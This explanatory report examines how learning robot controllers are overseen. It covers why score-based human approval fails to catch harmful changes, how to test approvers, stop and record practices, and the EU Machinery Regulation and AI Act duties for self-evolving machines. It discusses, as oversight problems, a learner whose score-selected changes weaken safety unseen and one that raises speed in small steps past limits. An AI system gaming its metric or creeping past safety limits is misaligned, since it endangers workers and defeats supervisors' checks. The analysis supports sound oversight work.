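Suppose the connector learner submits 100 changes that all raise the number of good boards per hour, but five of them also weaken the connection. An engineer who sees only that score cannot tell which five. Approving every change lets all five through, while rejecting 20 at random would, on average, stop one of them and discard 19 real improvements. The learner has already used the score to select these changes, so approval based on the same score adds no protection.

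The Trane trials provide an example of a misleading score. Early versions of the learner's model predicted energy use well, and an approver who looked only at the prediction error would have accepted them. But the conventional controller had taken nearly the same actions every day, so the model could predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the actions, and it was of little use for choosing between them.

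Luo and colleagues tested their models by changing one action at a time in the input and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. For example, running too many chillers when a building needs little cooling wastes energy, but the early models' predictions did not change with the number of chillers. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and made the average result across them its main criterion for releasing a new model, sometimes accepting a larger prediction error to improve that result.

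An engineer could test the connector learner in the same way, by using its model to predict how the peak force changes if the speed rises by 0.1 m/s. If the model predicts no change, the engineer should reject it, however well it predicts output. Approval is a real check when the approver has evidence the learner did not use, such as pull tests on 44 connectors made with each setting.

The plant can also test the engineer who approves the proposals. It could mix 20 deliberately bad proposals into the normal ones and block them from reaching the arm. If the engineer catches all 20, the true miss rate is probably below 14%. If the engineer approves most of them, the plant should stop counting approval as a safeguard.

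### Records, stops and the pace of work

A supervisor can judge a change much better with a plain record of it. For the connector cell, the record could report that the approach speed rose from 1.00 to 1.05 m/s because 256 cycles showed a saving of 0.1 seconds, that the peak force rose from 50 to 52 N, and that nobody has remeasured the stopping distance. The last item is the most useful because it identifies a gap in the evidence. The record should also include the setting's value at the last independent test, since small changes after that test can add up.

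Small changes are easier to judge than large ones, but there are more of them. The connector learner makes about 236 decisions a week. An engineer can review the week's changes in one sitting if the allowed range has been approved in advance.

People also need to be able to stop the cell without being punished for the lost output. The connector cell loses 60 boards in a ten-minute stop, and an operator whose bonus depends on output may hesitate. Targets set for the robot can also discourage stops. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the company counts each time a person has to pause or reset its humanoid robot, with a goal of zero per shift. That goal is reasonable for the robot, but if a manager applied it to the people on the shift, they could meet it by leaving a faulty robot running. A plant can avoid this by counting stops against the robot's record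 and never against the worker's.

Employers mostly present learning machines as a way to ease the load on workers. JSR's production technology manager said in 2022 that staff had reported a lighter burden, and that the workforce was ageing, with too few people to replace it. The general manager of Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor, a Chinese carmaker that is training humanoid robots on its factory floor, expects them to improve efficiency, lower costs and take over physically demanding and dangerous work (People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*). Jonathan Scholz, head of the start-up Reimagine Robotics, argues that a useful robot should learn from the person doing the work (Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026)).

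Workers' views are harder to find. Google's operators wanted less manual work, and one of them, Dan Fuenffinger, praised the system for learning to take advantage of cold weather. A robot trainer at the Liuzhou factory warned that changes in lighting or humidity can affect the robots' performance. These remarks come from a company post and state media, and none of them is about how fast people have to work.

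Pace matters more in the connector cell than in a control room, because a faster cell gives the tray worker more to do, whereas the JSR controller took over work from the people who supervised it. The score does not measure physical strain on the worker, such as a sore shoulder. The worker and the plant could agree on a maximum loading rate, which the plant would enter as a constraint alongside the 60 N force limit. If the plant later wanted a shorter cycle, it would have to negotiate a new rate or provide a machine to load the trays.

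## What the law requires of machines that change their own behaviour

Whoever builds a robot cell has legal duties. In the European Union, most of these come from the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, identified gaps in how the directive covered digital technologies, starting with the risks of robots that work directly with people.

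The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. A robot arm sold alone counts as partly completed machinery because it cannot yet perform a specific application. The finished connector cell counts as a machine, and its manufacturer is the company that assembles and sells it, or the plant if it builds the cell for its own use. The manufacturer must assess the risks, keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and put the CE marking on the machine to show that it meets EU requirements.

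### Limits on what a machine may learn

Under the Machinery Regulation, the risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. If the connector learner may choose speeds up to 1.5 m/s, the manufacturer has to assess 1.5 m/s before the cell starts production, even if the learner takes a month to reach that speed. The duty is less clear for changes that nobody intended. A learned policy might find a grip that sometimes throws a connector, and the manufacturer could argue that it had not foreseen this. The manufacturer can avoid most such arguments by deciding beforehand what the learner may change and blocking everything else.

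The strictest requirement is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems. A control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes the change. This expressly includes changes during a learning phase. The requirement applies to every machine, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by arguing that its software doesn't learn.

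The rule still allows learning during production, as long as the results are safe. Whether a particular speed is lawful therefore depends on the protection around the arm. The connector cell's protective field of 1.09 m allows up to 1.0 m/s, while a field of 1.57 m would allow 1.5 m/s, leaving aside any extra margin for software faults. The regulation sets no maximum speed or rate of change, so the manufacturer has to work out both.

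The rule seems to cover more than safety settings such as the length of the protective field. Section 1.2.1 states it once in a sentence about the limits of safety functions, and again further down without mentioning safety functions. The section also requires that a machine's parameters do not change in an uncontrolled way if this could lead to a hazardous situation, and an approach speed is clearly a parameter.

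### Extra duties for "self-evolving" machines

Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A higher speed does not itself breach this limit, because the arm still presses connectors along the same path, but it could make the arm overshoot the edge of its permitted space while braking. At 1.5 m/s, the arm travels 49 cm after the worker enters the field, compared with 25 cm at 1.0 m/s.

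It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. An engineer can correct a speed setting by typing in the old number. Correcting a neural network could take days of retraining, so a plant would probably need to keep the previous version ready to restore.

The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record how their safety software reaches its decisions and keep the records for one year. All machines must be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. The connector learner performs no safety function, so these rules don't clearly cover its speed changes. Section 1.1.9 may cover them, because it requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. If a new approach speed counts as a configuration change, the cell has to record all of the learner's roughly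 12,000 changes a year.

The one-year and five-year records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. These provisions do not give an injured worker or a safety representative the right to see the records. An authority can also request source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something people can understand, and a neural network's weights do not fit that definition. The authority might therefore receive the program that runs the network without any readable account of what the network has learned.

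Under section 1.1.6, which concerns the strain on operators, a self-evolving machine should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions, such as what it will do and why, in a way that operators can understand. In the connector cell, a display beside the trays could show that the arm will arrive slightly sooner from the next cycle because trials showed a saving. A cell that runs a learned policy could display the arm's next few movements, but not a comparable reason for them.

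Two other principles in that section, which apply to all machines, are that manufacturers should avoid work rates set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A learner that shortens the cycle goes against the first principle because the tray worker has to load faster, and having supervisors watch all day for rare faults goes against the second. But manufacturers only have to take these principles into account while reducing strain as far as possible, so an authority would probably find them harder to enforce than a limit on movement.

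### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, except those listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. For products in Part A of that annex, they must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by an EU country. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with built-in systems of this kind, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

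Part A does not cover the connector learner, because the learner's purpose is to raise output and a separate safety controller protects the worker. If the plant let the learner shorten the protective field whenever the arm moved slowly, the learner would help perform a safety function, and Part A would probably apply.

The regulation's main list defines 38 terms, but "self-evolving" is not one of them. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, which excludes a frozen network because it does not change once it is in use. This is the more natural reading, and it fits the risk assessment rule, which concerns behaviour that develops during a machine's life.

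On a broad reading, the term covers any model whose behaviour came from training. The main argument for this reading is the purpose of Part A. One ground for listing a product there is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a network with a million weights is hard to assess whether or not the weights still change. The wording favours the narrow reading, however, so manufacturers will be unsure which reading applies until a court or the Commission decides.

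The choice affects some products more than others. Suppose a company trains a network to detect people from laser scans, as Kim and colleagues did at Neuromeka, then freezes it and sells it as a separate protective device. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if harmonised standards (official European standards for meeting the law) cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in August 2026 that no such standards for AI were available yet under the regulation (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The company would therefore need an outside assessment under either reading.

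If a robot maker builds the same frozen network into its own machine, the broad reading requires an outside assessment but the narrow one may not. A cautious manufacturer would get the assessment anyway, because if it didn't and a court later ruled that the assessment was compulsory, it would have sold machines without the right to put the CE marking on them.

### What changed in July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine must undergo third-party assessment. The same applies to an AI system that is itself a regulated product.

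The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to products in Section B, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk.

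The Commission must now write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They will cover a learner only if it is a high-risk system.

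The Digital Omnibus also amended the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them, whatever its purpose.

Recital 7, part of the introduction that explains the law, concerns the first of these tests. According to the recital, a system intended solely for performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

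The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example that fits this rule. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission issued the draft in May 2026, before the amendment became law.

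### Is the connector learner high-risk?

Suppose the learner malfunctions and commands a speed of 1.5 m/s. In one version of the cell, the safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds 1.2 m/s, and the protective field is long enough to allow for a brief overshoot. The malfunction reduces production somewhat but does not endanger the worker, so the learner is not a safety component. In another version, only the learner's software limits the speed. The same malfunction sends the arm towards the worker at 1.5 m/s, and the protective field is 48 cm too short for that speed. The learner is then a safety component, even if its supplier describes it purely as an optimiser.

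It would probably still not be high-risk, because the connector cell doesn't seem to fit any category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation and so needs no third-party assessment. An injection moulding machine that a person loads or unloads by hand could be different, because it is in Part B of that annex. Manufacturers of Part B machines may assess them internally if they follow suitable harmonised standards. However, Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal commentary, reports that on the Commission's reading, choosing internal assessment does not take an AI system out of the high-risk class.

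| AI system | Safety component under the AI Act? | Machine or device in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector learner, with separate limits that protect the worker | No | Probably not | No |
| Connector learner, with nothing else limiting the speed | Yes, because of what its failure would do | Probably not | Probably not |
| Learner on a hand-loaded moulding machine, where its failure would injure people | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, Part B | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading |
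| Frozen network built into a machine to detect people | Yes, because of its purpose | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" | Depends on the same question |
| Network that detects people and keeps learning | Yes, because of its purpose | Yes, Part A | Yes |

The second row shows why a plant needs to check more than the AI Act. The learner there would probably fall outside the new AI requirements of 2028. But section 1.2.1 applies whether or not the learner is high-risk, and from 20 January 2027 a manufacturer could not lawfully sell that cell under it, because the control system does nothing to prevent a change to 1.5 m/s that could injure the worker.

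### When a change makes the plant the manufacturer

A plant that alters a machine after buying it can take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens when it carries out a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
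- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the cell's instructions allow speeds up to 1.1 m/s, and an engineer at the plant raises the learner's limit to 1.5 m/s. The manufacturer did not plan this change, and the faster arm increases the risk. Whether the change meets the last condition depends on the equipment. If the existing scanner can cover 1.57 m, the engineer only has to enter a longer protective field, and the change may not count as substantial because the plant adds no device. The change is substantial if a parts feeder blocks the scanner's view and the plant has to connect a second scanner to the safety controller. The arm also needs 2.25 times the acceleration to follow the same path at 1.5 times the speed, and if the plant has to reinforce the robot's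 base for this reason, the change is again substantial.

If the modification is substantial, the plant has to carry out a new risk assessment, prepare technical documentation and declare on its own responsibility that the cell complies. Even if it is not, the plant still has to protect its workers under national workplace law, which the regulation leaves in place.

The foresight condition is hard to apply when the learner itself makes the change. A manufacturer that installs a learner plans for the speed to change, even if it doesn't know to what values. If this general plan were enough, no change by a learner could be a substantial modification. It makes more sense to treat a change as foreseen only if the manufacturer covered it in the risk assessment. If the assessment covered speeds up to 1.1 m/s, a change to 1.5 m/s would then not count as foreseen.

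On that reading, a learner that reached 1.5 m/s by itself would have passed a limit that section 1.2.1 required the manufacturer to enforce. An authority would therefore probably first ask whether the manufacturer had sold a machine that broke the rules. The duties that follow a substantial modification fall on the "natural or legal person" who carries it out. Software is neither, and the regulation doesn't specify whether the company that supplied the learner or the company that runs it is responsible.

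The definition also has no rule for adding up small changes, so the arm could reach 1.5 m/s in steps each too small to require a second scanner.

### The dispute over moving machinery out of Section A

The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. Its article in Social Europe, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, starts with a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Confederation argues that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated acts are in place, and that nobody knows how complete those acts will be. It attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

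The change is meant to prevent two laws from regulating the same machine. The Digital Omnibus cites the risk of overlap and the specific nature of the machinery sector as reasons to regulate AI in machines through the sector's own law. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

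The gap is smaller than the "two-year limbo" the Confederation describes. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products had not started to apply when the change took effect. They were due in August 2027, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for lifts, toys and other regulated products as well. Machinery therefore loses one year of these duties compared with the original timetable. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on settings, movement space and records will still apply throughout that year. Those rules have no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements on training data or quality management, so the Confederation is right that some protection is missing.

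Until new standards exist, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The Confederation objects that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain. The objection is fair because the Commission hasn't yet added most of the requirements that those standards would help manufacturers meet.

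The Confederation also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a safety component further and exclude systems such as the forklift's brake. The present wording clearly includes that brake, since its purpose is to prevent injuries. The dispute makes little difference to the connector learner, which would probably have been outside the high-risk class before the change too, because the cell needed no third-party assessment then either.

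### The United States, Japan and China

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act places its duties on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's more specific standards require guards on dangerous moving parts and lockout during servicing. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

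Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health also places the duty on employers, who must install a fence or take equivalent measures if a running industrial robot could endanger workers. China has based national robot safety standards on earlier editions of ISO 10218.

These American and Japanese duties apply equally whether an engineer or software chose the speed. If the connector arm runs at 1.5 m/s with a protective field of 1.09 m, the employer is exposing the worker to the same hazard either way. The EU's rule takes effect earlier, because it requires the manufacturer to design the cell so that the learner can't select that speed. An American or Japanese plant could get similar protection by writing the same requirement into the purchase contract for a learning cell.
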